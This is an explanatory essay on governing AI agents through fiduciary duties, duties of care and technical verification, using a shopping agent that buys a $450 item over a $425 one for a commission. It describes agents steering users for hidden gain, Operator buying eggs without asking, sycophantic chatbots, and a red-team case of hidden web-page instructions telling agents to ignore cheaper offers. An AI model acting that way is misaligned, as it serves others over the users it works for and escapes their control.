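# Fiduciary duties and duties of care for AI systems as an alternative to technical verification

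## What fiduciary duties, duties of care and technical verification each require

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests before their own within a given relationship, as a lawyer must for a client. A duty of care requires someone to act as competently and diligently as a reasonable actor in the same role would. Both duties help people rely on experts whose thinking they cannot inspect, because disloyal or careless experts can be held liable. Lawyers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether these duties could govern AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal, choose the steps themselves and act through tools, accounts or messages. Nobody can yet prove that such systems will reliably do what their users want. Some writers would make AI companies fiduciaries of their users, while others would hold the companies to a duty of care and make them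 pay for harm caused by carelessness. Some critics think both duties fit software badly, and others would first insist on technical verification, which means establishing from evidence about the system itself, by proof, testing or inspection, that it will behave within stated limits.

An example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) shows the differences. A user tells an AI agent to buy a certain item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. To make the example specific, suppose the deal is a commission on each sale. The user gets the right item for less than the limit and may never learn that a cheaper offer existed. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a real commission of this kind. Daydream, an AI shopping service, receives 20 per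 cent for driving sales, though this does not by itself mean that it steers anyone to the more expensive offer.

The user is the principal, the person on whose behalf another person or an AI agent acts. The deployer is the company that runs the AI agent for users, and the developer, which may be another company, trained the underlying model. Under fiduciary law, the questions would be whose interests the purchase served and whether the user knew about the commission. Under a duty of care, the question would be how well the AI agent searched for and compared offers. Technical verification would require evidence, before any purchase, that the system picks the cheapest matching offer whatever commission the sellers pay.

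### Why the law created fiduciaries

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) traces fiduciary duties back to Hammurabi's Code and explains them as a result of specialisation. People cannot train as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser whenever they need one, so they entrust their health, lawsuits and savings to specialists. Those specialists can abuse the power this gives them, and their clients often cannot tell.

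Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, splits this inequality of knowledge into two stages. Before the work starts, the principal has trouble judging the other party's competence. Afterwards, the principal has trouble judging whether the work went well, because close monitoring is expensive and simple performance measures are misleading. In the purchase, the user could not know beforehand how well the AI agent compares prices, and afterwards sees only a receipt for $450.

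Alces (2021) observes that the person who depends on a fiduciary usually lacks the expertise to specify the terms of a detailed contract, and the time or expertise to monitor whether the other side keeps them. "Under $500" is an incomplete contract because it leaves out commissions, delivery dates and what to do when two sellers offer the same thing. Sitkoff (2013), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, credits two analyses from the early 1990s, one by Cooter and Freedman and one by Easterbrook and Fischel, with founding the economic account of how the law handles such gaps. In Easterbrook and Fischel's version, as Benthall and Shekman present it, the duties of loyalty and care stand in for the terms the parties would have agreed to if they could have negotiated everything, and a court fills in the details once it knows what happened. The fiduciary can charge more in return for the opportunities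 that the duties rule out.

A fiduciary relationship therefore differs from an ordinary bargain, in which each side may pursue its own interests. A shop can charge $450 for something its rival sells at $425 without wronging anyone. According to Sitkoff's summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2014), a fiduciary has to be "other-regarding", because the power to act for someone is open to abuse.

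### The duties of an agent in American law

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Every such relationship is fiduciary. American lawyers commonly look up the rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law. It is not a statute, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, groups an agent's duties into six categories. The table applies them to the purchase, assuming that the deployer counts as the user's agent.

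| Duty | What the agent must do | What a court would ask about the $450 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (§ 8.01) | Act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship | Did the choice of seller serve the user or the deployer? |
| No secret profit (§ 8.02) | Take no material benefit from a third party by using the position | Did the seller pay, and did the user agree to that? |
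| Confidentiality (§ 8.05) | Keep the principal's confidential information from serving anyone else's purposes | Did the seller learn that the user would go up to $500? |
| Disclosure (§ 8.11) | Make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to the task or that the principal would want | Did the user hear about the $425 offer and the commission? |
| Care (§ 8.08) | Show the care, competence and diligence normal among agents in similar circumstances | Did the search cover the sellers that a competent buyer would check? |
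| Obedience (§ 8.09) | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Did the AI agent buy the right item for less than $500? |

The purchase appears to pass the last test, but a price ceiling doesn't by itself permit an agent to spend the full amount. DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants done, and that the duty of loyalty sets the benchmark for that inference. Riedl and Desai give an example with a human agent. An employer sends someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the buyer gets them for $9,000, bills the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. This breaches the duty of loyalty even though the buyer stayed within the budget.

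Under the rule against secret profit, an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal cannot show any harm, and even if the agent believed there would be none. An undisclosed commission would therefore have breached the duty even if both sellers had asked $450.

A principal can recover either the loss that the breach caused or the agent's gain from it. At a commission of 20 per cent, the user lost $25 and the deployer gained $90, so the user would recover more by claiming the gain. A court may also order the agent to forfeit pay for the period of disloyalty, although recent decisions treat forfeiture as discretionary. DeMott points out that forfeiture may be the only workable remedy where the agent made nothing and the principal can prove no loss.

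A principal's consent can excuse an agent's commission if certain conditions are met. Under the rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the agent must act in good faith and disclose every material fact it knows or should know, unless the principal already knows the facts or does not wish to know them. The principal must also agree either to a specific transaction or to a specified type of transaction that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A vague line about "partners" in a user agreement would probably not meet that standard. The duty of care is easier to change, because principal and agent may agree to raise or lower the level of performance in terms too general to excuse disloyalty.

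### Loyalty and care

Loyalty concerns whose interests the work serves, and care concerns how well someone does it. Benthall and Shekman summarize this distinction as "intention" and "execution". Two variations on the purchase show the difference. In the first, nobody pays a commission, and the AI agent misses the $425 offer because it stopped at the first page of results. The agent is not disloyal, because no interest competed with the user's. The user is still $25 worse off, and the dispute is about the standard of care, the benchmark of reasonable conduct against which a court judges whether someone met the duty. In the second, the AI agent searches thoroughly and finds the $425 offer, but passes over it because of the commission. The agent did the work competently but served the wrong party, so it failed in loyalty rather than care.

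Real AI failures can involve carelessness without any sign of divided interests. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses a web browser, spent $31.43, including delivery and fees, on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post reporter. The reporter said it had not asked first, although OpenAI had designed it to seek permission before significant actions.

"Intention" is an awkward word for software, as Desai and Riedl's variant of the purchase shows. An AI agent buys a phonograph for $350 when an identical one is available for $300, because the more expensive shop has pledged to help end animal cruelty and the model's training favoured that value. Desai and Riedl count this as a failure of loyalty, even though nobody takes a commission, because the choice served something other than the user's interest. That seems right for the general duty of loyalty, but the case fits the rule against secret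 profit poorly because there is no profit to hand over.

A duty of care can also protect people outside the duty of loyalty, which a fiduciary owes to the principal. A driver, for example, owes care to strangers. Someone who causes harm by falling below the standard of care is liable for negligence, even without a prior relationship of trust. (Under strict liability, a defendant is liable whether or not it was careless.) A law that imposed only a duty of care on AI companies could therefore protect bystanders whom an AI agent harms, but it might do little about an agent that competently makes a purchase from the wrong seller.

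### Why the duty falls on a company

An AI agent cannot owe any of these duties itself. A Restatement comment quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* rules out computer programs as principals or agents and classes them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kleinberger (2011) notes that an organisation can be an agent but a machine cannot, even when it acts as a go-between. The comment qualifies its position with the words "at present", and Powell argues that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law.

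A practical obstacle is that the threat of liability cannot deter AI agents, which, as Cheong and colleagues put it, have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A $25 judgment against the software would be uncollectable. Holding the software liable might also let the company avoid responsibility. After an Air Canada chatbot promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, the airline argued to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl think the airline's argument was quite predictable, and warn that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will use it to limit their own liability.

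Treating the AI agent as an instrument explains why the buyer, who is most naturally the person using it in the purchase, has to pay the seller $450, but it doesn't explain what the deployer owes the buyer. The table above applies only if the deployer itself agreed to act on the buyer's behalf and subject to the buyer's control. Courts decide this by looking at the substance of the arrangement, not its label. DeMott reports that a clause disclaiming fiduciary duties has no effect if the rest of the agreement sets up an agency relationship. It is arguable whether a shopping service's agreement does this, and proposals to make AI companies fiduciaries are partly an attempt to remove the doubt.

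### Three forms of technical verification

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. Engineers state the desired property in an exact language, they or a program construct a proof that every possible run of the software has it, and a checking program goes through each step. For the purchase, let *O* be the set of matching offers under $500, *p*(*x*) the price of offer *x*, *c* the list of commissions that sellers pay, and *a*(*O*, *c*) the offer that the software buys. A specification could then require that

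*p*(*a*(*O*, *c*)) ≤ *p*(*x*) for every offer *x* in *O*, and

*a*(*O*, *c*) = *a*(*O*, *c*′) for any two lists of commissions *c* and *c*′.

The first line means that the software always buys at the lowest price. The second means that changing the commissions never changes the choice, even between sellers who ask the same price. Desai and Riedl suggest that a requirement to avoid conflicts of interest in commercial transactions may be clear enough for companies to build to it and show that they did.

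Behavioural testing means running a system on sample tasks and inferring from the results how it will behave in use. A tester might set up 1,000 mock purchases, with the more expensive seller paying a commission in half of them, and compare how often the AI agent buys the more expensive item with and without a commission. Red-teaming is a form of behavioural testing in which testers try to provoke a failure, for instance by hiding instructions in a seller's web page for visiting AI agents to ignore cheaper offers.

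An inspector of a model's internals starts with the parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and the intermediate values that the model computes on its way to an answer. The inspector looks for a pattern in these values that corresponds to something meaningful, such as the fact that a certain seller pays, and can then suppress that pattern to see whether the model's choice changes from the $450 option to the $425 one. If it does, that is evidence about why the model made its original choice.

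### Answering afterwards for what nobody assured beforehand

Verification happens before the act, so if it succeeds, the $450 purchase never happens. A legal duty mostly takes effect later, when someone discovers the commission, a court reviews what the deployer did, and the deployer pays. The court might rely on the trace, the log of the AI agent's tool calls, messages and actions during the task, which could show that the search returned both offers.

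The division is not absolute. Kolt notes that fiduciary rules also aim to expose conflicts of interest before they do damage, and a deployer that expects a court to take away its commission has less reason to arrange one. It still has some reason if the worst that can happen is handing back the $90, because a deployer that sometimes goes undetected profits overall. Legal duties and technical verification can also be combined. The NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability* describes research on how to verify that AI systems comply with the duties of loyalty and care, which would make those duties the specification that systems are checked against.

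The case is harder when nobody has verified that an AI agent will stay within stated limits on some kind of task. The question is then whether holding a company responsible for disloyalty and carelessness justifies relying on the agent for that task anyway. The duties may be worth having even if they don't justify that reliance. A user who gets $25 back has been compensated, but this justifies the original reliance only if the harm was of a kind that money can put right and the user had a fair chance of discovering it.

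Human professionals are a precedent for combining duties with testing. Clients trust lawyers without proof of what they are thinking, but a lawyer who owes loyalty and care has usually also passed a bar examination before taking a first client, and a doctor has sat exams and practised under supervision. These are behavioural tests in the sense used above, because an examiner sets sample tasks and infers from them how the candidate will perform later. An AI agent that gave medical advice under duties alone would therefore face a lighter regime than a newly qualified doctor. The person sent to buy widgets needs no licence, however, and the law has long relied on duties alone for errands of that size.

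## The case for making AI companies fiduciaries of their users

Agency law does not settle whether a deployer owes its users loyalty. People who want to make AI companies fiduciaries would resolve this by requiring the deployer, and in some proposals the developer too, to put users' interests first within the tasks users delegate, regardless of the terms of service.

### From platforms to AI agents

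The idea began in the 2010s, when the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that the law treat digital platforms such as search engines and social networks as "information fiduciaries". Under this proposal, as Goodman (2026) describes it in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, platforms would have had to keep users' data private and secure and act in users' best interests, much as doctors and lawyers must. Balkin and Zittrain's example of disloyalty was Google's behavioural advertising, which uses people's online activity to decide which advertisements they see.

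Benthall and Shekman note that legislators in Congress, Massachusetts and New York proposed bills along these lines, but Goodman counts the idea among the platform proposals that the United States never adopted. The European Union adopted a narrow version in its Data Governance Act of 2022, which envisages that companies owe a fiduciary duty to individuals whose data they pass on to other organisations.

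Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that the American proposal failed because platforms were the wrong target. Fiduciary law has always required a relationship with a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation of power, and a vulnerability that comes from trust, and platforms lack these. Someone scrolling through a social network has not given it a particular task, so it is hard to say what a loyal network would do differently. By contrast, a user who tells an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500 has set a purpose and handed over the power to spend money, and will probably not check the result against other shops.

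Companies also invite this trust by marketing AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions. Marks points out that an AI system, unlike any traditional technology, can itself create the duty through what it says and how it presents itself to users. A court would look at how the company markets and designs the system, what role the system claims in conversation, and how users rely on it. The deployer would then owe loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of what the system took on. It would not owe everything that a doctor owes a patient just because its chatbot gives medical advice, since users may reasonably expect something different from a "doctor bot". It also could not escape its duties through standard terms of service. Marks argues that a company that encourages users to trust it as a fiduciary, but disclaims the responsibility, is the kind of opportunist that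 fiduciary law exists to stop.

The features that Marks relies on don't always occur together. Users clearly delegate authority to a shopping agent but may place little personal trust in it, while a lonely user may completely trust a companion chatbot that has no authority to do anything. Marks therefore places systems on a spectrum, from those that companies deliberately market for traditional fiduciary roles to those onto which users project an authority that nobody claimed. This is sensible, but companies whose systems fall in the middle would not know what they owe until a court told them. AI agents are the easier case because the user's instruction records the delegation.

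### Users and shareholders

The best-known objection to information fiduciaries, made by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen in 2019, is that a company cannot loyally serve both its users and its shareholders when their interests conflict. Many companies that build AI products operate under Delaware corporate law, and according to Benthall and Shekman, their directors' only pressing fiduciary obligations are to shareholders. In the purchase from the previous section, shareholders would want the $90 commission on the $450 sale, while the user would want the $425 offer. Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) also attributes to Khan and Pozen the objections that such duties would be hard to enforce at the scale of a platform and that the fiduciary label might crowd out stronger measures.

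Benthall and Shekman reply that directors already have to pursue profit within the law. If a statute made the company a fiduciary of its users, the duty would be one more legal constraint, like a pollution limit. Breaking it would hurt shareholders too, through fines and lost goodwill. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that in health care and finance, duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

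These replies seem to answer the legal objection, since directors who obey a statute do not betray their shareholders. They do less to address the incentive problem, because a company that earns its revenue from commissions or advertising will read its duty to users as narrowly as it can. Lange adds that the comparison with finance is imperfect. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can remove the commission and keep the advice. But a company may have trained its commercial AI assistant to keep people engaged, and current methods struggle to separate that aim from the rest of the model's behaviour.

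A fiduciary duty would therefore partly regulate business models. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, expects such duties to push providers of AI agents away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. A deployer that charged a flat monthly fee would not gain the $90 from the more expensive seller. Khan and Pozen's objection applies most strongly to companies whose revenue depends on the conflict of interest, which are the companies that advocates of the duty most want to change.

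### Why disclosure is not enough

A milder rule would let deployers take commissions as long as they told users. Genasci Smith and colleagues see some value in this, but disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to assess it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. It works even less well when an AI agent makes the purchase, because the user may never see the offers the agent passed over or how it chose between them. If the agent picks a $450 offer, a notice that the deployer "may receive a commission" doesn't reveal the $425 offer that the user would have seen by comparing shops themselves.

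The brief's main example is Amazon. In April 2025 the company introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, and in May 2026 it folded this into "Alexa for Shopping". The service is convenient, but Amazon also has reasons to keep shoppers in its app, collect data on purchases from its competitors and favour its advertising partners. According to the brief, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. This is evidence of an incentive and of secrecy about it, but it does not establish that Amazon steers anyone.

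Existing American rules largely do not address the problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against AI companies such as DoNotPay, but for exaggerating what their products could do. State laws and the EU's AI Act attach obligations to listed uses such as hiring or housing, and those lists do not cover a purchase that costs the user slightly more.

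Genasci Smith and colleagues would give developers and deployers four obligations. They would have to disclose any material commercial relationship that could influence the AI agent's decisions, such as referral fees. They could not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests, for instance by booking an affiliated hotel when cheaper and better-reviewed ones are available. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. For certain high-stakes actions and in sensitive fields such as financial services, they would need the user's explicit approval before the agent acted.

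The proposal is deliberately narrow. Its scope follows the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the US workplace pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An AI company would owe loyalty only while an agent under its control acted with a user's delegated authority, and only within that delegation. It would not owe that duty when selling the same user a laptop as an ordinary retailer. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also start with sectors that already have regulators, such as health care and finance. This makes the duty easier to introduce, but their own hotel example, like the $450 purchase, would probably have to wait.

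### Courts or Congress

Marks thinks courts can start treating AI companies as fiduciaries now, because judges have long examined the facts of new relationships to decide whether they are fiduciary. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt this, because an agency relationship requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions, and a user who can stop or redirect a piece of software doesn't have that control over the company behind it. They therefore treat agency law as a template for a duty that a statute or regulator would have to impose.

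The two positions are closer than they look, since agency is only one route to fiduciary status. Benthall and Shekman note that courts may also impose fiduciary duties on someone who cultivates a relationship of trust, claims expertise, gives advice that a person relies on and has that person's complete trust. Lange adds that a company can undertake to act in users' interests through the design of its product, whatever the terms of its contract. A company that sells an AI therapist might well meet these tests. A shopping service, whose users mostly want a good price, would be much less likely to, so the argument that a statute is necessary is strongest for the routine errands that AI agents perform.

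### The AI AGENT Act

U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The bill would give users a right to send an AI agent of their choice to large online platforms, and would impose duties on the agents in return. Warner's office writes in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards "must behave in a fiduciary-like manner". The discussion draft of the bill, released on 29 June, lists the duties without using the words "fiduciary" or "loyalty". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the introduced bill has the same main provisions, and calls the duties "fiduciary-style".

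The draft covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The rules extend to agents that the platforms themselves supply, so, as Goodman notes, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa acted in the shopper's interests. They would not cover an agent that deals only with small shops. The definition also requires the authorised dealings to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. Read literally, this would exempt a secretive agent from the rules, which is almost certainly not what Warner intended.

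A covered agent may not manage purchases or accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. It must safeguard the user's data and may not sell it or use it for advertising or profiling. It may hand its authority to another company's AI system only if the user specifically authorises this and the other system takes on the same duties.

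Unlike agency law's rule against secret profit, the draft's ban on self-dealing applies only where the user suffers a detriment. It might therefore not cover an undisclosed commission on the $450 purchase if both sellers had asked that price. The draft also has no separate duty to disclose commissions, which is the first obligation that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose. The ban's wording is awkward because the commission goes to the company that runs the software, not to the software itself, but a court would probably read the ban to cover the company's gain. The draft separately requires the provider to take reasonable measures to keep its agents compliant, and makes it answerable for "a pattern or practice" of violations.

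In another respect the draft is stricter than agency law, because contracts, terms of service and "any form of user consent" cannot waive, limit or modify the duties. Under agency law, a principal can normally agree to a particular conflict of interest after full disclosure. Under the draft, a user could not knowingly accept a free AI agent that sometimes chose a more expensive seller because that seller paid the deployer a commission. To stop companies from obtaining consent through terms that almost nobody reads, Warner rules out some bargains that informed people might want.

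An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except any the user had told it to delete. A user who had overpaid would still need a reason to ask for the records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for auditable records.

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used the platforms' new interfaces. The FTC could let them register by attesting to their own compliance, and it or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. It is unclear from the draft whether an agent could start work before that evaluation was finished. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking the duties.

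The bill comes closest to technical verification in its certification scheme. An approved body would publish standards at least as demanding as the statutory duties and periodically assess agents against them. A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would have to treat the provider as compliant unless the evidence showed otherwise. The value of that presumption depends on the quality of the assessments. No single provider or platform may own or control a certifier or supply most of its revenue, but a certifier could still earn all its revenue from the companies it certifies.

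The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. If an AI agent cost 100,000 people $25 each, that would be 100,000 violations. This addresses a weakness of private lawsuits, since hardly anyone sues over $25.

The bill leaves a large gap where an AI agent acts without authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and receives a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not settle whether the user, hotel, platform or provider bears the loss, or when an AI agent's act legally binds the user at all. It would set up a working group of federal agencies on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by AI agents, but the group would be tasked with proposing ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government, with no mention of users. Genasci Smith and colleagues also note that NIST would have to publish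 standards for verifying an agent's identity and authority, but registered providers would not have to adopt them.

Their brief, published in August 2026, still calls the bill a discussion draft, although Warner had introduced it the month before. The Senate's record of the introduced bill lists Warner as the only sponsor and ends with its referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day of introduction. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and a member would have to introduce it again in the next Congress. Warner has already had to do this with the ACCESS Act, a 2019 bill that would have let people move their data between social networks. Warner reintroduced it in 2023 with four co-sponsors, under the official title *To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs* (2023), and again in 2025 with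 two.

### Whether the technology is ready

Goodman objects that the technology the bill depends on does not yet exist. To meet the duties, a provider would need reliable records of what an AI agent did and why, a dependable way to withdraw the agent's authority, and better security controls than any available today. Even a well-meaning provider may be unable to fully control its agents, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible.

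The criticism applies more to proving disloyalty than to keeping the records the draft requires, because those are records of actions, which a trace can supply. The reasons behind an action are much harder to record, and a dispute about steering may depend on them. A regulator has some evidence if the trace shows that the agent found the $425 offer and ignored it. But if the agent never searched that seller's site, the trace will not show whether training had taught it to prefer sellers that pay.

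Goodman does not think this is reason enough to reject the bill, because legislators can demand more than current technology delivers and push companies to develop it, provided that public institutions can follow through. But Goodman doubts whether the FTC can act as independently as the registration scheme assumes, since in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the agency's commissioners.

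### A breach without harm

Lange's version of the fiduciary argument partly avoids the problem of reading an AI agent's reasons, because it locates disloyalty in the company's decisions. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment free of that conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, a company wrongs its users if it lets its interest in keeping them engaged shape an AI assistant in ways that conflict with their interests, whether or not any of them is harmed.

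Lange makes a moral claim about how AI companies should organise themselves, and it applies to whichever company controls the relevant choices. A company takes on the duties when it designs a system that invites continuing reliance, such as an assistant that someone has used for months, customised and trusted with personal information. Lange's account therefore fits companions and long-term advisers better than tools for one-off errands, such as a single purchase. Genasci Smith and colleagues instead attach the duty to delegated authority, however briefly it lasts.

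Lange distinguishes three kinds of signal a company might use to train and adjust its system. Signals that track benefit to the user create no conflict of interest. User satisfaction is an imperfect measure of benefit, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. Relying on it becomes disloyal if the company knows the measure is misleading and keeps it because correcting it would reduce engagement. Signals tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest outright.

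A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect the company's judgment, and if that is also impossible, it must stop the activity. A shopping service could eliminate its conflict by refusing commissions, or try to neutralise it by keeping all information about commissions from the model and from the staff who train it. Lange proposes similar measures for AI assistants, including separate teams for engagement and for design choices that affect users, independent review of training, and records of why the company made each important choice.

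This makes some breaches easier to find. An auditor can check whether the engagement team sets the training targets by reading the company's documents and interviewing its staff, without interpreting the model or finding an injured user. Lange concedes that companies might adopt such measures for show and leave the conflict in place. The approach also does little to address bad behaviour that no commercial interest caused. Models tend to flatter users because human raters reward agreement during training, and Lange notes that this happens whatever the company's source of revenue.

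Lange's other duties address some of the remaining problems. Care includes a duty to investigate. Someone with delusional beliefs may not notice that a chatbot has been reinforcing them for weeks, but the company can look for such patterns across many users and is in breach if it doesn't. Meeting this duty requires the company to watch its users more closely, which reduces their privacy. Candour requires companies to announce material changes. Lange cites De Freitas and colleagues' 2024 study of the companion app Replika, in which the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold after an unannounced update.

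The duty of good faith is the most debatable. Suppose a company makes its assistant push back against users more often because it sincerely believes this is good for them, even though it expects engagement to fall. It announces the change and explains why. Lange still finds a breach, because users never authorised the company to impose its own view of their good. Benthall and Shekman lean towards the opposite view, interpreting loyalty as service to the user's best interests because they think instructions to complex software are always incomplete. A company that made its assistant less flattering could therefore satisfy their version of the duty but violate Lange's, unless its real reason was to meet legal or safety requirements or it let users choose.

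### Designing a fiduciary AI system

Benthall and Shekman's procedure for designing or auditing a fiduciary AI system begins with two non-technical steps. The designer first establishes the context, including its purpose, the roles people play in it and the rules that apply. For the purchase, the context is buying goods for someone else. The designer then identifies the principals. The shopper is a principal, but the seller and the deployer's advertising partners are not, although the system deals with them too.

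Next comes an assessment of the principals' interests within that context. One method is to express them as a reward function, which gives a number to each action according to how well it serves the user. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* E[*V*(*s*′) | *s*, *a*].

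Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *V*(*s*′) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on, E is the average over what might happen, and *β*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The system chooses the action with the highest *Q*.

Later rewards hardly matter in a one-off purchase, so suppose that *r* is minus the price. The $425 offer then scores −425 and the $450 offer −450, and the system buys the cheaper one. Suppose the developer then adds the deployer's commission to the reward with weight *w*. The $450 offer now scores −450 + 90*w*, which is higher than −425 when *w* exceeds 25/90, or about 0.28. The system can therefore choose the more expensive seller even when its reward weights a dollar of the user's money more than three times as heavily as a dollar of commission.

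A user's real interests are harder to specify than a price. A designer can try to infer them from what people do, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and people often want a fiduciary because they do not act in their own best interests. Asking people what they prefer is also unreliable, because their answers change with the wording of the question. Benthall and Shekman suggest combining behaviour and stated preferences, perhaps with measures of well-being. Goodman raises the same difficulty for the AI AGENT Act, since shoppers care about quality, status and ethics as well as price. An honest mistake about what a user wants may look just like a deployer favouring its partners.

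The law sometimes simplifies the assessment by defining people's interests for them. Under the prudent investor rule, trustees serve beneficiaries by following modern portfolio theory, the standard approach to balancing risk and return, and need not ask about each beneficiary's political objections to certain companies. Legislators could write a comparable rule for shopping, but it would ignore real differences between shoppers.

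If a system serves several principals, its designer must decide how to combine their interests. Suppose that 1,000 users want the same $425 item and the seller has ten. The duty of impartiality, which the law already applies to trustees, forbids the deployer to favour the users who earn it the most money, though it does not require equal treatment. Benthall and Shekman warn that a system that keeps learning people's interests while it operates is open to manipulation, because users can gain by misrepresenting what they want.

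In the fifth step, loyalty, the designer first trains the system on the assessed interests without adding conflicting aims, which in the purchase example means setting *w* to zero. The designer then adds rules specific to the context, such as collecting no more data than the task needs and telling the user about possible conflicts. These rules matter because the reward function will always be incomplete, and research cited by Benthall and Shekman shows that omissions can lead to arbitrarily harmful behaviour.

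The last duty is care, which requires the designer to be well informed about what could go wrong. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that defends an addictive product by arguing that engagement shows what users want. A court that knew the research on addiction and well-being could find the company negligent for relying on engagement, even in good faith. Care also covers choices that engineers tend to leave at default settings, such as the assumptions a model uses to generalize from its training data to new cases.

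Benthall and Shekman argue that these steps may be necessary for complying with the law but are never sufficient, because a court may later interpret loyalty or care in a way the designer did not foresee. They suggest that legislators could create a safe harbour, a defined level of conduct that counts as compliance. The certificates in Warner's draft would protect companies less than a safe harbour, since the FTC could still prove a breach by an AI agent that had passed its assessment.

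## The case for a duty of care enforced by liability

The fiduciary proposals protect the person who delegated a task, while supporters of a duty of care focus on the harm, whoever suffered it. They argue that a court can decide a case without knowing how the AI system works, by asking whether the company behind it took reasonable precautions or, under a stricter rule, only whether the system caused the harm.

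### Risky agents without intentions

The central statement of this view is *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024). Balkin had earlier helped propose the idea of information fiduciaries. The essay starts from the fact that many legal rules make liability depend on what the person who caused the harm knew or intended. In the United States, for instance, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model that invents a list of crimes by a public figure has no such state of mind, so a company might escape liability by using software instead of an employee.

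Courts already have two ways of dealing with intentions they cannot observe, and Ayres and Balkin would extend both to AI. The first is to ascribe an intention. If someone acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow, the law treats that person as having intended it. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The second way is to apply an objective standard, such as the standard of care in negligence, which ignores what the defendant was thinking.

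For AI, the objective standard would apply to those who design, maintain and use the program. A court would ask whether they behaved reasonably, even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. If a human would face negligence, strict liability or a fiduciary's duties, the company would face the same rule. A company therefore generally could not lower the standard it has to meet by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

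This is sometimes stricter for software than for people. Ayres and Balkin reply that the lenient rules exist to protect human liberty, because people who fear liability for honest mistakes may keep silent. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, but its developer might censor it. A company worried about defamation suits could make its model refuse to discuss public figures at all, and users would lose true answers along with false ones. A negligence standard requires only reasonable safeguards, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

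The defamation example also shows what the duty would involve. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model predicts text and does not research a topic before answering. Its designers would owe reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering harmful output, testing thoroughly and updating the system as new problems appear. They would also have to warn users when a model is especially unreliable, but a warning would not excuse careless design. If one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each would owe the care appropriate to its role, though it may be hard to prove which one caused the harm. Users who publish a model's claims about someone would have to take reasonable steps to check them first.

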